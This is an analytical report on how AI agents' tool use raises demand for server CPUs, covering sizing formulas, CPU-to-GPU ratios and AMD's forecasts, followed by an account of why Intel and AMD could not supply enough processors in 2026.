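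Toolformer is a somewhat cleaner check, because its calculator runs on WolframAlpha's computers and should take the same time whatever CPU the local machine has. The model's share of the running time fell from 88% to 77%, and the formula gives the same drop if the new GPU is about 2.2 times as fast. That speed-up is plausible for the H200, although both percentages are rounded and the calculation counts all time outside the model as calculator time.

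In practice, C and G rarely stay fixed. Chang and colleagues switched a research agent from DeepSeek's V4-Pro to the smaller, faster V4-Flash. Total running time fell from 14 hours to 10, and the share spent outside the language models rose from 51% to 62%, consistent with the formula. But the time outside the models also fell, from about 7.1 hours to 6.2, so the two runs did not involve identical work.

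The bottleneck can also move back to the GPU. Operators usually process several requests together on one GPU to save money, which slows each request down. When Chang and colleagues went from one request at a time to four for an agent that operates a computer desktop, the time per token rose from 7 to 30 milliseconds, and the model became the slowest part instead of the desktop. Larger models and longer reasoning also shift the bottleneck to the GPU. Faster GPUs therefore increase the need for CPUs only to the extent that AI companies don't use the extra speed to run larger models and generate more tokens.

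Falling model prices change the split of costs in the same way. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running three OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer set of command-line tasks. CPU and memory for the sandboxes made up 16.4% of the cost with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. They attribute the sandboxes' growing share to cheaper models, since CPU rental prices have hardly changed. These percentages measure spending rather than CPU use, because a customer who rents a sandbox for the whole task also pays for it while the CPU waits for the model.

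### Why a share of time is not a number of processors

Li and colleagues give an example of two agents that each need a CPU every other second and wait for the model in between. If each agent has its own CPU, both CPUs are idle half the time, but a single CPU can serve both agents if they take turns. Tools take 50% of each agent's time in either case, but sharing halves the number of processors needed.

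Real sandboxes are idle for longer than that. In controlled tests with two open-source agents, Park and colleagues found that sandbox CPUs were idle more than 80% of the time, with short bursts of heavy use during tool calls. Records from about 100 sandboxes at the Chinese financial-technology company Ant Group showed similar spikes. Agents also wait for people. Chang and colleagues examined 35,037 sessions with a commercial coding agent over one day. In the median session, the model and the tools together were active only 20% of the time, and the agent spent the rest waiting for things such as a person's approval or next instruction.

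Energy use also suggests that time share is a poor measure of the amount of computing. On the machine with the H200, SWE-Agent spent up to 65% of its time in tools. According to Raj and colleagues, the CPU accounted for 10% to 16% of the energy that it and the H200 used above their idle level when only a few tasks ran at once, and 33% when 128 did.

The number of cores in use is roughly the number of agents running at once, multiplied by the share of time each spends in tools and the number of cores a tool keeps busy. The CPU figures from Choi and colleagues already combine the last two factors. At 0.22 cores each, 1,000 coding agents would keep an average of 220 cores busy, fewer than the 256 in one of AMD's largest Venice processors. The same number of retrieval agents would need 860 cores, or more than three such chips. These figures are rough because the tests ran on an older EPYC and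 a virtual CPU is not a full core.

The average is also the minimum an operator would need. A company that reserved two cores for each of its 1,000 coding agents would need 2,000 cores, or about eight of the same chips, even though the agents would use only 220 cores on average. Memory can raise the number of servers further, because idle sandboxes still occupy it and a server may run out while many of its cores are free. Chang and colleagues found that a sandbox typically needed about 0.8 gigabytes at its peak, but one reached 28 gigabytes while compiling and testing software.

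Sharing cores among more agents is risky because several may start heavy commands in the same second. Each command then gets less of the CPU and takes longer. If an agent is trying to make a program run faster, the delay also distorts its measurements. An agent that requests ten cores and gets six may conclude that its latest change slowed the program down. Li and colleagues found that crowded servers could both raise and lower agents' scores on such tasks. An operator whose customers run these tasks has to keep some cores free for the busiest moments, even if those cores sit idle for most of the day.

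## From agent workloads to server orders

Companies that run more agents need CPUs for more than sandboxes. On AMD's May 2026 earnings call, Lisa Su divided the server CPU market into three categories: general-purpose servers, head nodes, and servers that do the work of agents (AMD, 2026). Agents increase the need for all three, but by different amounts, and often a different company pays for each.

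### Three kinds of demand

Agent servers, the newest category, hold the sandboxes in which agents' tools run. At the June conference, AMD's Jean Hu said that racks of these servers sit between a data center's traditional servers and its GPUs. Matt Ramsay added that buyers mainly want to know how many agents they can run at once per rack or per megawatt, which favors chips with many cores. Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that AMD's Helion, a rack design with no GPUs, holds up to 144 Venice processors. At 256 cores each, those processors total 36,864 cores.

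Head nodes need fast cores and quick connections to the GPUs more than they need many cores. Agents add to their work because the whole history of the task passes through the head node again on each turn. But the number of head nodes depends mostly on how many GPUs a company buys. A company that buys AI servers gets the same CPUs whether it plans to run agents or an ordinary chatbot.

Agents increase the load on general-purpose servers by using the ordinary business software that runs on them. Ramsay said that between two calls to the model, an agent may have to fetch data from a company's accounting system, customer records or payment system. For example, a bank's agent investigating a disputed card payment might request the transaction from one system, the customer's address from another and earlier disputes from a third. Bank employees used to make the same requests, but an agent can make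 as many in a minute as an employee makes in an hour.

The extra load depends on how much CPU time each request takes. If the bank ran 10,000 agents and each sent one request every ten seconds, its systems would receive 1,000 requests a second. At 0.05 seconds of CPU time per request, that would keep 50 cores busy. If each request searched years of transactions and took a full second, it would keep 1,000 cores busy. Su expected the general-purpose market to grow by a low double-digit percentage a year, up from single digits in the past but much slower than the market for agent servers.

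This traffic is also the hardest kind to trace to an order. A bank with idle database servers can absorb it without buying anything. When the bank needs new machines, it orders ordinary servers from a company such as Dell. It may replace some old ones at the same time, in which case Intel and AMD see a single order that covers both the added traffic and the replacements.

AMD is designing different chips for the three roles. In slides presented in July, AMD (2026) matched a 256-core version of Venice to agent servers and a version with faster cores to head nodes, and showed separate designs for both roles in the generation planned for 2028. Designing a chip is expensive, so AMD evidently expects demand for agent servers to last. The division is less strict in a data center, where an operator short of one model can often use another.

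### How many processors the agents need

Written as a formula, the previous section's rough estimate of the cores that agents use is:

cores needed = agents running at once × share of time in tools × cores per tool call

Suppose 10,000 agents run at once, each spends 25% of its time using tools, and each tool call keeps two cores busy. On average, 2,500 agents are using tools at any moment. They need 5,000 cores, or about 20 CPUs with 256 cores each.

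The operator also needs spare cores for moments when more agents than usual call tools. If the agents act independently, the number using tools has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 43. Planning for three standard deviations above the average would cover all but roughly one moment in a thousand. That would take about 5,260 cores for 2,630 agents, or 21 CPUs, only one more than before.

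Small operators need a proportionally larger margin. With 100 agents, the same calculation allows for 38 using tools at once, against an average of 25, so the operator needs about 50% more cores than the average load requires. Real agents also aren't fully independent. For example, hundreds of coding agents may start running tests soon after an office opens, which requires a larger margin.

Reserving cores requires far more CPUs than this. If each agent keeps its two cores for its whole task, the operator needs 20,000 cores, or about 78 CPUs.

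The type of agent matters almost as much. The hypothetical agents average half a core each, between the figures Choi and colleagues measured for coding agents and for document-retrieval agents. Two companies with the same number of agents could therefore place very different orders, depending on what the agents do and how each company assigns cores.

Orders also depend on expected growth. A company that has 78 CPUs and expects to run twice as many agents by the time new servers arrive has to order another 78. If it raises its forecast to three times as many, it has to order 156, so the order doubles before any additional agent is running. Longer lead times also increase orders, because the company has to order for growth further ahead. If the company later expects only 50% growth, its next order shrinks even though the number of agents is still growing.

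### How many CPUs for each GPU

People in the industry usually discuss this demand as a ratio of CPUs to GPUs. Su said in May that data centers used to have one CPU for every four or eight GPUs, and that the ratio was "getting closer to a 1 to 1 configuration". With enough agents, she added, there could be more CPUs than GPUs. For a data center with 100,000 GPUs, the difference is large:

| CPUs per GPU | CPUs needed for 100,000 GPUs |
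|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 12,500 |
| 1 to 4 | 25,000 |
| 1 to 2 | 50,000 |
| 1 to 1 | 100,000 |

Su was describing the direction of change and said the ratio was "very hard to call exactly". TrendForce's *AMD Lifts Server CPU Outlook to 35%+ CAGR, $120B by 2030* (2026) retells this with less caution, describing an industry moving to a one-to-one ratio in its next generation of data centers.

The ratios she compared also cover different sets of CPUs. She said the older ratios covered CPUs "primarily just as a host node", while the newer one includes the CPUs that run agents' tools. Part of the increase could therefore come from counting servers that the older ratios left out. For example, if a company already had a separate building full of CPU servers for its AI work, including them would move its ratio toward one-to-one even if it had added no servers.

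Another problem is that the ratio counts chips, which vary widely in core count. AMD's Helios, its new rack for AI models, has 72 GPUs and about 4,600 CPU cores, equivalent to 18 Venice chips with 256 cores each. That is one CPU for every four GPUs, but 64 CPU cores per GPU, the same as in a server with one 64-core CPU per GPU. A buyer who replaces small CPUs with large ones can therefore give each GPU more cores while the ratio stays the same or falls.

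Helios is the best available check on Su's claim, because AMD designed it for the agents she was describing and large customers are using it. According to Kovar, Su said that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks running by November. Each rack still has one CPU for every four GPUs, the upper end of the range she gave for the past. A company with 100,000 GPUs in Helios racks would have about 1,390 racks containing 25,000 CPUs. To reach one-to-one, it would need another 75,000 CPUs in agent servers, which would fill about 520 Helion racks.

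Those 520 racks would have 19.2 million cores. By the sizing formula, they could support 38.4 million agents at once, or 384 per GPU, if each agent used half a core on average. They could still support 96 per GPU if the operator reserved two cores for each agent. Raj and colleagues ran 128 coding tasks together on one GPU, but with a fairly small model. The largest models need several GPUs each and usually serve fewer users per GPU. A one-to-one ratio with 256-core chips therefore looks excessive for the agents in this example, unless their tools use much more than two cores. With 64-core chips, the same number of CPUs would support only 24 agents per GPU at two reserved cores each, which is much more plausible.

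At a conference in July, AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, said today's agents need roughly four times as much CPU work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AMD's CTO on why agentic AI needs more CPUs*. Quadrupling the CPUs in a system with one for every four GPUs would bring the ratio to one to one. But the extra work may not require four times as many chips, because a new processor can have several times as many cores as an old one. A customer replacing 64-core chips with the largest version of Venice would get four times as many cores from the same number of processors.

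AI companies might also pay for the extra CPUs by buying fewer GPUs. When an analyst asked Su about this in May, she said the demand was largely additional, because agents need GPUs to run their models and also create work for CPUs. But she also said CPUs would take up a larger percentage of each gigawatt of computing. In a data center with a fixed power supply, that leaves less power for GPUs. Her answer therefore depends on companies continuing to build new data centers, as they were in 2026.

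### What buyers have ordered

The clearest evidence for agent demand would be a large order of CPUs without GPUs from a company that runs agents. Public announcements rarely separate CPU orders from GPU orders. Meta, for example, agreed to deploy up to six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several generations, starting with Helios racks, which come with their own CPUs. Su said in November that OpenAI chose Turin processors as head nodes for the first AI accelerators it designed itself. Both deals will use many EPYC chips, but the chips will serve as head nodes, which these companies would need even if nobody used agents.

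AMD began shipping the GPUs for Helios in volume in the third quarter of 2026 and expected the first systems to ship in the fourth, so neither can have caused the waits that customers reported between January and March. The CPUs that were short that winter were mostly established models for ordinary servers.

A statement AMD made to investors in November 2025 fits that shortage better. AMD said that hyperscalers were greatly expanding their general-purpose computing as they ran more AI, and that many customers planned "substantially larger CPU build outs over the coming quarters". AMD said this before the long waits became public, so it did not invent the explanation afterwards. The statement shows that customers connected their CPU purchases with AI, although AI includes search, data preparation and chatbots as well as agents.

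By November 2026 AMD was attributing orders specifically to agents. Su said cloud providers had added significant EPYC capacity in the third quarter for "personal and enterprise agents". She is well placed to hear what cloud companies plan to do with their servers, but they rent many of those servers to other businesses, and a server bought for agents can run a website the next day. Her remark is useful evidence of why cloud companies were buying, but it doesn't give the number of processors.

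### Forecasts for 2030

AMD has also forecast how much customers will spend on server CPUs in 2030, and it raised that forecast twice in about eight months. The growth rates in the table are AMD's, and the last column shows the 2025 market size implied by each forecast.

| Date of forecast | Market in 2030 | Annual growth | Market in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about $60 billion | about 18% | $26.2 billion |
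| May 2026 | over $120 billion | over 35% | $26.8 billion |
| July 2026 | about $220 billion | over 50% | about $26 billion |

For the first two forecasts, the 2025 figure comes from dividing the 2030 market by five years of growth. At 18% a year, a market grows by a factor of 1.18⁵, or about 2.29, so $60 billion in 2030 implies $26.2 billion in 2025. At 35% a year, the factor is 4.48, so $120 billion implies $26.8 billion. AMD gave the 2025 figure directly in July, and going from $26 billion to $220 billion takes growth of about 53% a year.

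All three forecasts therefore start from nearly the same market size and differ because of their growth rates. Because growth compounds, raising the rate from 35% to 53% adds about $5 billion to the forecast for 2026 but about $100 billion to the one for 2030.

Su said in May that AMD had based its forecast on what customers expected to buy over the longer term and on its own analysis of their workloads. Both methods have weaknesses. Su had reported in March that customers badly underestimated their needs in 2025. During a shortage, they have a reason to overstate them, because a supplier may reserve more chips for a customer with ambitious plans. AMD's analysis depends on quantities that nobody can measure yet, such as the number of agents in 2030.

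Agents account for most of the increase. Hu said in June that they would make up more than half of the 2030 market. *1200亿→2200亿美元！AMD重估AI时代CPU*, 李's article on a Barclays research note, reports that AMD kept that proportion when it raised its forecast in July. That would be more than $110 billion. If general-purpose sales grew by 12% a year from $26 billion, they would reach about $46 billion, leaving up to $64 billion for head nodes. On these assumptions, the forecast without agent servers would be at most $110 billion, still more than four times the 2025 market.

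While questioning Hu in June, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had suggested a market of up to $200 billion. Hu replied that AMD didn't know how other companies defined the market. In December 2025, another question had concerned why Nvidia's estimate for the whole data-center market was three or four times AMD's. Hu explained that AMD counted only the "silicon addressable market opportunity", meaning the kinds of chips it could sell, including accelerators, CPUs and networking chips (AMD, 2025). By July AMD's forecast for CPUs was higher than the figure attributed to Huang, so both companies expected the market to become several times larger.

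These forecasts measure spending, which can grow faster than the number of chips. Hu expected average prices to keep rising as customers bought processors with more cores. If the average price doubled by 2030, AMD's forecast would imply about 4.2 times as many processors as in 2025, not 8.5 times. A factory planner would need the lower number, but would also have to account for larger chips taking up more of each wafer.

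AMD repeated the $220 billion figure on its August earnings call, as CRN's *AMD Q2 Earnings* reports, and still used it in early December, according to 东方财富网's *AMD预计2030年服务器CPU市场规模达2200亿美元 Agentic AI推动需求增长* (2026). Memory shortages could keep the market from reaching that size even if the demand exists, because customers might be unable to get enough memory for their servers. According to EconoTimes' *AMD Projects 2027 Server Revenue Doubling as Memory Could Limit Growth* (2026), Papermaster said some memory suppliers expect shortages to last through 2030.

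The early forecasts matter more to the 2026 shortage than the latest one. Growth of 18% from $26 billion would produce a market of about $31 billion in 2026, while growth of 35% would produce about $35 billion. A chipmaker that had arranged supply for the lower figure could fill only about 87% of the orders at the higher one. An error of that size could use up the industry's stock of finished processors, even without a $220 billion market or one CPU for every GPU.

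Outside the largest cloud companies, the change was less visible. In late October 2026, a senior executive at an American systems integrator, which assembles and installs computer systems for businesses, told the trade publication CRN that its corporate customers were not yet building data centers for agents that need one CPU per GPU. *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) reports that the executive, who spoke anonymously and whose firm is an Intel partner, had not seen the CPU shortages Intel was describing. The executive suspected that server makers such as Dell and Supermicro had secured enough chips for corporate buyers, whose needs are fairly predictable, while the largest cloud companies tried to buy everything available.

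This is one firm's experience, and it doesn't contradict what Su said about cloud providers, but it does raise doubts about how much corporate demand came from agents. Su had said in May that enterprise customers also wanted far more CPUs because of AI, and AMD's July slides cite a survey in which 95% of enterprises expected to use agents by 2027. But a company can use agents without buying a server for them by renting computing from a cloud provider. The integrator's executive did expect corporate customers to run more AI models in their own data centers eventually, and said those systems need "way more CPUs".

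## Why Intel could not make enough server processors

Some Chinese customers waited up to six months for Xeons made on production lines that Intel had decided not to expand. Intel responded by making fewer PC chips and more server chips. Its server sales rose quickly, but demand rose faster, and by autumn Intel was short of its newer Xeons too. On October 29, 2026, Lip-Bu Tan told investors that three problems were limiting supply. According to Martin, they were the yield and cycle time of the Intel 3 process node, an industry-wide shortage of substrates, and an explosion at an Intel factory in Israel.

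### Which process node makes which Xeon

| Xeon generation | Code name | Node for the processor cores | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | Sapphire Rapids | Intel 7 | on sale since 2023 |
| Fifth | Emerald Rapids | Intel 7 | on sale since 2023 |
| Xeon 6 | Granite Rapids | Intel 3 | Intel's largest server product |
| Xeon 6+ | Clearwater Forest | Intel 18A | in volume production |
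| Next | Diamond Rapids | Intel 18A-P | samples only |

Intel 7 is the oldest node in the table. Intel used to call it 10nm Enhanced SuperFin, according to TechSpot, and its executives still call the chips made on it 10-nanometer products. Intel also uses the node to make Raptor Lake, a 2022 family of PC processors that still sells well, and the chiplets that connect Granite Rapids to network cards and other devices. In early 2026 Intel therefore needed Intel 7 capacity for the older Xeons, many PC chips and a part of every Granite Rapids.

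A contributor to the chip-industry forum SemiWiki concluded that Intel 7 was the node in short supply that winter. Intel was still increasing production on Intel 3, and its newest node, Intel 18A, was not running at full capacity. The argument relies partly on inference from Zinsner's statements, but it fits the reports from China, where both rationed Xeons were Intel 7 products. Intel could not have used the spare 18A capacity to supply those customers without redesigning Emerald Rapids for that node.

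### Why Intel had not expanded its older lines

Intel 7 was in short supply long before server orders jumped. In April 2025 Intel said that it lacked capacity on the node and expected the shortage to "persist for the foreseeable future", according to *Intel 7 having capacity constraints*, a post by Y.H on the same forum. The shortage then came from PC buyers choosing chips one or two generations old over Intel's latest. TrendForce reported that in October 2025 Zinsner said Intel had no plan to add capacity on its 10-nanometer and Intel 7 lines and was steering customers toward other products. According to CRN's *How Intel Got Caught Off Guard By A CPU Shortage Again*, on the October call Intel was surprised by demand for older PC chips, and by January it was surprised by demand for Xeons, especially from hyperscalers.

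Intel's decision not to expand capacity was defensible in 2025, because new equipment would have taken many months to produce finished chips, and Intel wanted its customers on newer nodes by then.

Intel may also have cut the capacity it already had, which is harder to defend. In *How Intel Came Crashing Back to Earth After Its Trump Bump*, Nenni reposted a January 2026 note by Wall Street Journal reporter Robbie Whelan. Whelan wrote that Tan, after taking over in March 2025, cancelled two planned factories in Europe, further delayed one in Ohio and refused to build new lines without committed customers. To save cash, Intel also took machines for its older nodes out of service and wrote down their value. When Xeon orders surged, it had too few machines left to raise production.

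Whelan gets the Xeon code names wrong, and Intel's executives did not mention idle machines in their prepared remarks that month. Still, the SemiWiki contributor noted that Intel 7 chips were short even though Intel was losing sales and market share, which is easier to explain if capacity had shrunk as well. The cuts probably made the shortage worse, but they cannot have started it, since Intel disclosed it only about a month after Tan arrived. Daniel Nenni, an administrator of the forum, instead blamed customers' forecasts and argued that nobody could have predicted the surge in AI, which would explain why Intel added no machines but not why it removed some.

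### Moving wafers from PC chips to server chips

Intel could shift production from Raptor Lake PC chips to Emerald Rapids server chips without new equipment because both use the Intel 7 node. Intel loads a different set of photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's patterns, and starts fewer PC wafers and more server wafers. Manufacturing Dive reports that Zinsner called the imbalance between supply and demand "largely a win".

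The shift also made financial sense. Server CPUs sell for thousands of dollars each, as 3DTested points out, while even the most expensive PC chips rarely sell for more than $500 or $600. Zinsner had said in October 2025 that Intel would prioritize server chips over entry-level PC parts.

But Intel can switch production only between chips made on the same process node. Taking Raptor Lake off an Intel 7 line makes room for Emerald Rapids, or for the connecting chiplets in Granite Rapids, but not for the Granite Rapids cores, which need Intel 3. Switching is also slow, because of the half-year production delay that Zinsner described in January.

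Intel also had to keep supplying PC makers, partly with chips from other nodes. 18A chips grew from less than 5% of Intel's PC processor revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to about one-third in the third quarter, according to *인텔, 3분기 매출 증가에도 주가 급락...PC 침체 4분기 전망이 발목* (권, 2026). Each laptop maker that switched from Raptor Lake to an 18A chip freed some Intel 7 capacity for servers.

In July, Tan and Zinsner reported that operating profit from PC chips had fallen by about $173 million from the previous quarter, although revenue rose 15%. They blamed inventory charges that Intel took while adjusting its factories to demand for PC and server chips. The autumn drop in PC orders should free more Intel 7 wafers, but any wafers that Intel switched to Xeons in October would not become finished processors until around the spring of 2027.

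### Yield and cycle time on Intel 3

By October the main constraint had moved to Intel 3, the manufacturing process Intel uses, mostly in Ireland, to make the Granite Rapids cores. Tan said the process's yield and cycle time were improving but that he was "demanding significant execution from the team".

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a server chiplet measures 600 square millimeters, so that about 90 fit on a wafer. If defects land at random, the expected share of chiplets without any is

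yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the chiplet's area in square centimeters. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, D × A is 0.6 and the yield is 55%, or 49 good chiplets. Halving the defects raises the yield to 74%, or 67 chiplets. The table compares this with a small PC chip of 100 square millimeters, about 640 of which fit on a wafer.

| Chip | Good chips at 0.1 defects per cm² | Good chips at 0.05 defects per cm² |
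|---|---|---|
| Server chiplet, 600 mm² | 49 | 67 |
| PC chip, 100 mm² | 579 | 609 |

The cleaner process gives over a third more server chiplets from the same wafers, but only 5% more PC chips. A large chip is more likely to contain a defect, so reducing defects helps most with the products that Intel was short of. The table uses invented chip sizes and defect rates because Intel doesn't publish its own. At the higher defect rate, switching a wafer from small PC chips to server chiplets gives Intel 49 chiplets instead of 579 PC chips, and a large Xeon may need two or three chiplets.

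A defect doesn't always ruin a chip. If it damages one core, Intel can switch that core off and sell the processor as a cheaper model. Hutcheson (2026) writes in *The Chip Insider®–The New Intel Trinity* that the shortage led customers to buy more of these lower-grade parts. If Intel could sell a third of the 41 defective chiplets in the example, the usable number would rise from 49 to about 63 without any improvement in manufacturing. Some of Intel's extra supply in 2026 may therefore have been lower-grade processors that customers were less willing to buy before the shortage.

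Cycle time is how long a wafer takes to pass through the factory. Suppose a line starts 1,000 wafers a week and each takes 20 weeks. If Intel cuts that to 18 weeks, 2,000 wafers come out sooner than planned, and then output returns to 1,000 a week. Output stays higher only if the line can also start more wafers, for example because its machines break down less often.

Intel did make progress on Intel 3. Tan and Zinsner credited better yields and cycle times, especially on Intel 3, for part of the rise in data-center profit in the first quarter, and they said in July that Intel 3 had beaten its second-quarter volume target. 권 reports that by the third quarter, Intel 3 output had risen by a mid-teens percentage since the first quarter and its manufacturing cost had fallen by about 15%. But Intel's data-center revenue grew by 43% over the same period, and orders still exceeded supply.

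### Substrates for EMIB packages

Granite Rapids and Clearwater Forest use a packaging technology called EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge). Each bridge is a sliver of silicon set into the substrate beneath the edges of two neighboring chiplets, and it carries signals between them much faster than ordinary wiring. The substrate is organic, meaning it is mainly layers of resin and copper. It has to be large and flat, with precisely placed recesses for the bridges, which makes it harder to produce than the substrate under a simple PC chip.

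Tan called the shortage of these advanced substrates "industry-wide". If Intel has silicon for 100,000 processors in a quarter but substrates for only 90,000, it can sell 90,000. A better yield on Intel 3 would then produce more unpackaged chiplets without increasing sales. Extra substrates wouldn't increase sales either if silicon were the scarcer part, so Intel has to fix both problems to ship many more Xeons. Neither Tan nor Zinsner said how many sales Intel lost to each problem, and outsiders can't tell which limited sales more.

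Intel had known about the substrate shortage for at least a year. Zinsner mentioned it on the October 2025 call and again in January, April and July. Intel's engineers could improve yield in the company's own plants, but other companies make the substrates, so Intel could only order earlier and commit to larger purchases. In its second-quarter results, published in July, Intel (2026) listed substrates, equipment and clean rooms among the things it was spending more on.

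Competition for substrates may increase in 2027. Intel also sells packaging to other chip companies, and it expects customers of EMIB-T, a newer version of its EMIB packaging technology, to start large-scale production that year. An expansion of its plants in Malaysia will give Intel more room to assemble packages, but it will still need substrates for them.

### The explosion at Kiryat Gat

On October 14, 2026, an explosion at Fab 28, Intel's factory in Kiryat Gat, Israel, killed two workers and seriously injured a third. According to Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026), workers were unloading a gas cylinder from a truck when its neck blew apart. Tom's Hardware's *Two killed, one seriously hurt in explosion at Intel’s chip plant* reports that the fire involved nitrogen trifluoride, a toxic gas that chipmakers use to clean their equipment.

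Fab 28 makes Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids, along with Raptor Lake and other PC chips, so the explosion affected Intel 7, the node that had been short since 2025. Two days later, *Intel silent on Israeli Fab 28 output after deadly blast* (Hsiao, 2026) still described Intel 7 as "capacity-constrained". Intel had chosen not to expand the node, so it had little spare capacity elsewhere to make up for the lost wafers.

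The factory closed for about two weeks. Zinsner said on October 29 that he expected production to resume by the end of that week, and that staff were still working out which wafers on the line were usable. He estimated that Intel would lose about $300 million of revenue in the fourth quarter, and expected a similar effect in early 2027, according to HardverFokusz's *Halálos robbanás az Intel izraeli gyárában* (2026). A two-week closure can affect two quarters because a factory holds wafers at every stage of production. Wafers that were almost finished would have become processors in the fourth quarter, while those at an early stage would have reached customers in 2027.

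Intel also expected the shutdown to lower its fourth-quarter gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by two percentage points. It forecast a 38% margin on revenue of about $15.5 billion, or $5.89 billion in gross profit. Without the accident, a 40% margin on $15.8 billion would have given $6.32 billion. The difference of about $430 million is larger than the lost revenue of about $300 million, so Intel's estimate probably includes scrapped wafers and the cost of an idle factory.

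The accident made customers wait longer for older Xeons. It was a fairly small setback for Intel's server business as a whole, since $300 million is about 4% of what its data-center division earned in the third quarter.

### What became of the January promise

Zinsner had promised that supply would improve from the second quarter, but it improved earlier. The figures below are in billions of dollars, and the forecast is the midpoint of the range Intel gave for the quarter.

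| Quarter of 2026 | Forecast revenue | Actual revenue | Data-center revenue | Data-center growth on a year earlier | PC revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.2 | 13.6 | 5.1 | 22% | 7.7 |
| Second | 14.3 | 16.1 | 6.3 | 59% | 8.9 |
| Third | 16.3 | 16.5 | 7.3 | 78% | 8.1 |

The first quarter was supposed to be the worst, but Intel's factories produced more than the company had expected. Some of the extra sales also came from what Zinsner called "previously reserved inventory", stock that Intel had already written down because it doubted it could sell it. Part of the $2.8 billion of finished goods Intel held at the end of 2025 was chips that few customers wanted until they could get nothing else, which helps explain why Intel still described its buffer as depleted.

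In April Zinsner said that supply would keep growing in the second half, but at "a more measured pace" than he had expected in January, because the first half had been so strong. In July he said that near-term growth, especially for servers, would come mostly at the end of the third quarter and in the fourth. *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026) reports that the third quarter brought the fastest data-center growth in 15 years. PC revenue fell 5% from a year earlier. The explosion then reduced the fourth-quarter increase.

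Intel therefore kept its promise about supply, but the shortage continued because demand kept growing. Zinsner raised his outlook for server demand in both April and July. In July an engineering executive at Nor-Tech, a Minneapolis server builder, said he had not seen much easing of Intel's component shortages (Kovar, 2026, *Intel CEO*). Nor-Tech was waiting six to eight weeks, sometimes a little longer, which was much better than six months but still far from the one or two weeks that had once been normal.

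In October, according to 권, Zinsner said that data-center revenue for 2026 would be about $10 billion higher than Intel had expected at the start of the year. Intel's forecasts imply data-center revenue of about $7.9 billion in the fourth quarter and $26.6 billion for the year. Subtracting $10 billion leaves an original expectation of about $16.6 billion, slightly below the division's 2025 revenue of about $17 billion. These figures are approximate, and Zinsner had spoken on a January call of a likely "strong year of growth", so the plan may have been a little higher or may date from before that call. Even so, Intel had little reason to keep old machines running or order new ones when it expected roughly flat sales.

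Revenue growth is a poor guide to how many more processors Intel made. Jon Peddie Research found that shipments of x86 server CPUs rose by 23% in the year to the third quarter, and Intel's shipments probably rose by less, since AMD gained share. Intel's data-center revenue rose by 78%, so it took in at least 44% more for each processor it shipped. Custom chips, which Intel counts in the same division, explain some of the difference, but Intel's published growth rates imply that they brought in only about $0.6 billion of the division's $7.3 billion. Higher prices and a shift to more expensive models contributed more to the record quarter than additional chips did.

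### New money and new capacity

Intel raised its spending plans during 2026. In January it expected capital expenditure for the year to be the same as or slightly below the $17.7 billion of 2025. In April it expected flat spending, and in July it expected to spend more than $20 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, most of it in the United States.

In August Intel raised $20 billion by selling new shares. *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) gives the completed amount as $23 billion. Both figures are probably right, because the difference is exactly 15%, the usual size of the option that lets the banks running a share sale sell extra stock. Tan said Intel was using the money to improve its manufacturing capacity. He also expected capital expenditure and commitments to buy key components to "increase significantly over the next several quarters".

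In the spring, Intel paid about $14.2 billion, including $6.5 billion of new debt, to buy back a 49% stake in Fab 34, its plant in Ireland. The deal entitles Intel to all of the factory's profits, but it added no machines and so did not increase supply.

The money from August will take time to increase the supply of processors. If a machine that Intel ordered that month takes nine months to arrive and start work, and a server CPU takes another six to nine months to make, the first additional chips will ship between late 2027 and early 2028. Some equipment will help sooner, such as a machine that clears a bottleneck near the end of a line and so speeds up wafers already in progress.

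Intel's 18A process offers the quickest relief because the factories already exist. Its output rose by more than 50% in the second quarter, about 25% above target, and the cost of making 18A chips fell by about 40% between the first and third quarters. Intel launched Clearwater Forest, its first server processor made with 18A, in the second quarter and was producing it in volume by October.

Clearwater Forest can replace only some of the missing Xeons, however. It has only small, efficient cores, which suit large numbers of light tasks better than programs that need a fast individual core. It also competes for 18A wafers with PC chips such as Wildcat Lake, a cheap laptop processor that was sold out in October despite the weak PC market. Only its compute chiplets use 18A, while the chiplets beneath them use Intel 3, the connecting ones use Intel 7, and the package needs an EMIB substrate,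 so each of the year's shortages can still delay production.

Diamond Rapids, the next Xeon with large cores, is due to enter volume production in 2027 on an improved version of 18A. The Hungarian site HardverFokusz reported in an October headline that Intel had begun to equip Fab 62, a new factory in Arizona. A factory at that stage is unlikely to ship many processors before 2028, when Intel also plans large-scale production on 14A, the node after 18A.

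## Why AMD could not get enough chips from TSMC

Intel switched production lines from PC chips to server chips, but AMD had no lines of its own, so it had to ask TSMC for more wafers when orders for EPYC chips rose. AMD still increased its output of server CPUs faster than Intel did in 2026, largely because it had already arranged for a big increase in 2025.

### How AMD gets wafers

Large customers tell AMD roughly how many processors they expect to need, and AMD asks TSMC for enough wafers on a particular process node to make them. TSMC decides how much capacity to promise each chip designer. AMD then orders the wafers, arranges packaging and testing, and waits six to nine months for finished processors.

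How much AMD could sell in the spring of 2026 therefore depended on what it had requested from TSMC in 2025. When Lisa Su forecast on May 5 that server CPU revenue would grow by more than 70% in the second quarter, the wafers were already in TSMC's factories. Because processors were scarce, her forecast was mostly an estimate of how many AMD could supply.

At the June conference, Matt Ramsay said investors had underestimated how much growth AMD had requested from TSMC for 2026 and 2027, and that TSMC had already "granted" it. AMD's sales support his account, since its server CPU revenue grew by more than 50% in the first quarter and most of the chips behind that growth must have started production between April and September 2025. Unlike Intel, which seems to have planned for roughly flat server sales in 2026, AMD had planned for rapid growth, but it still ran short.

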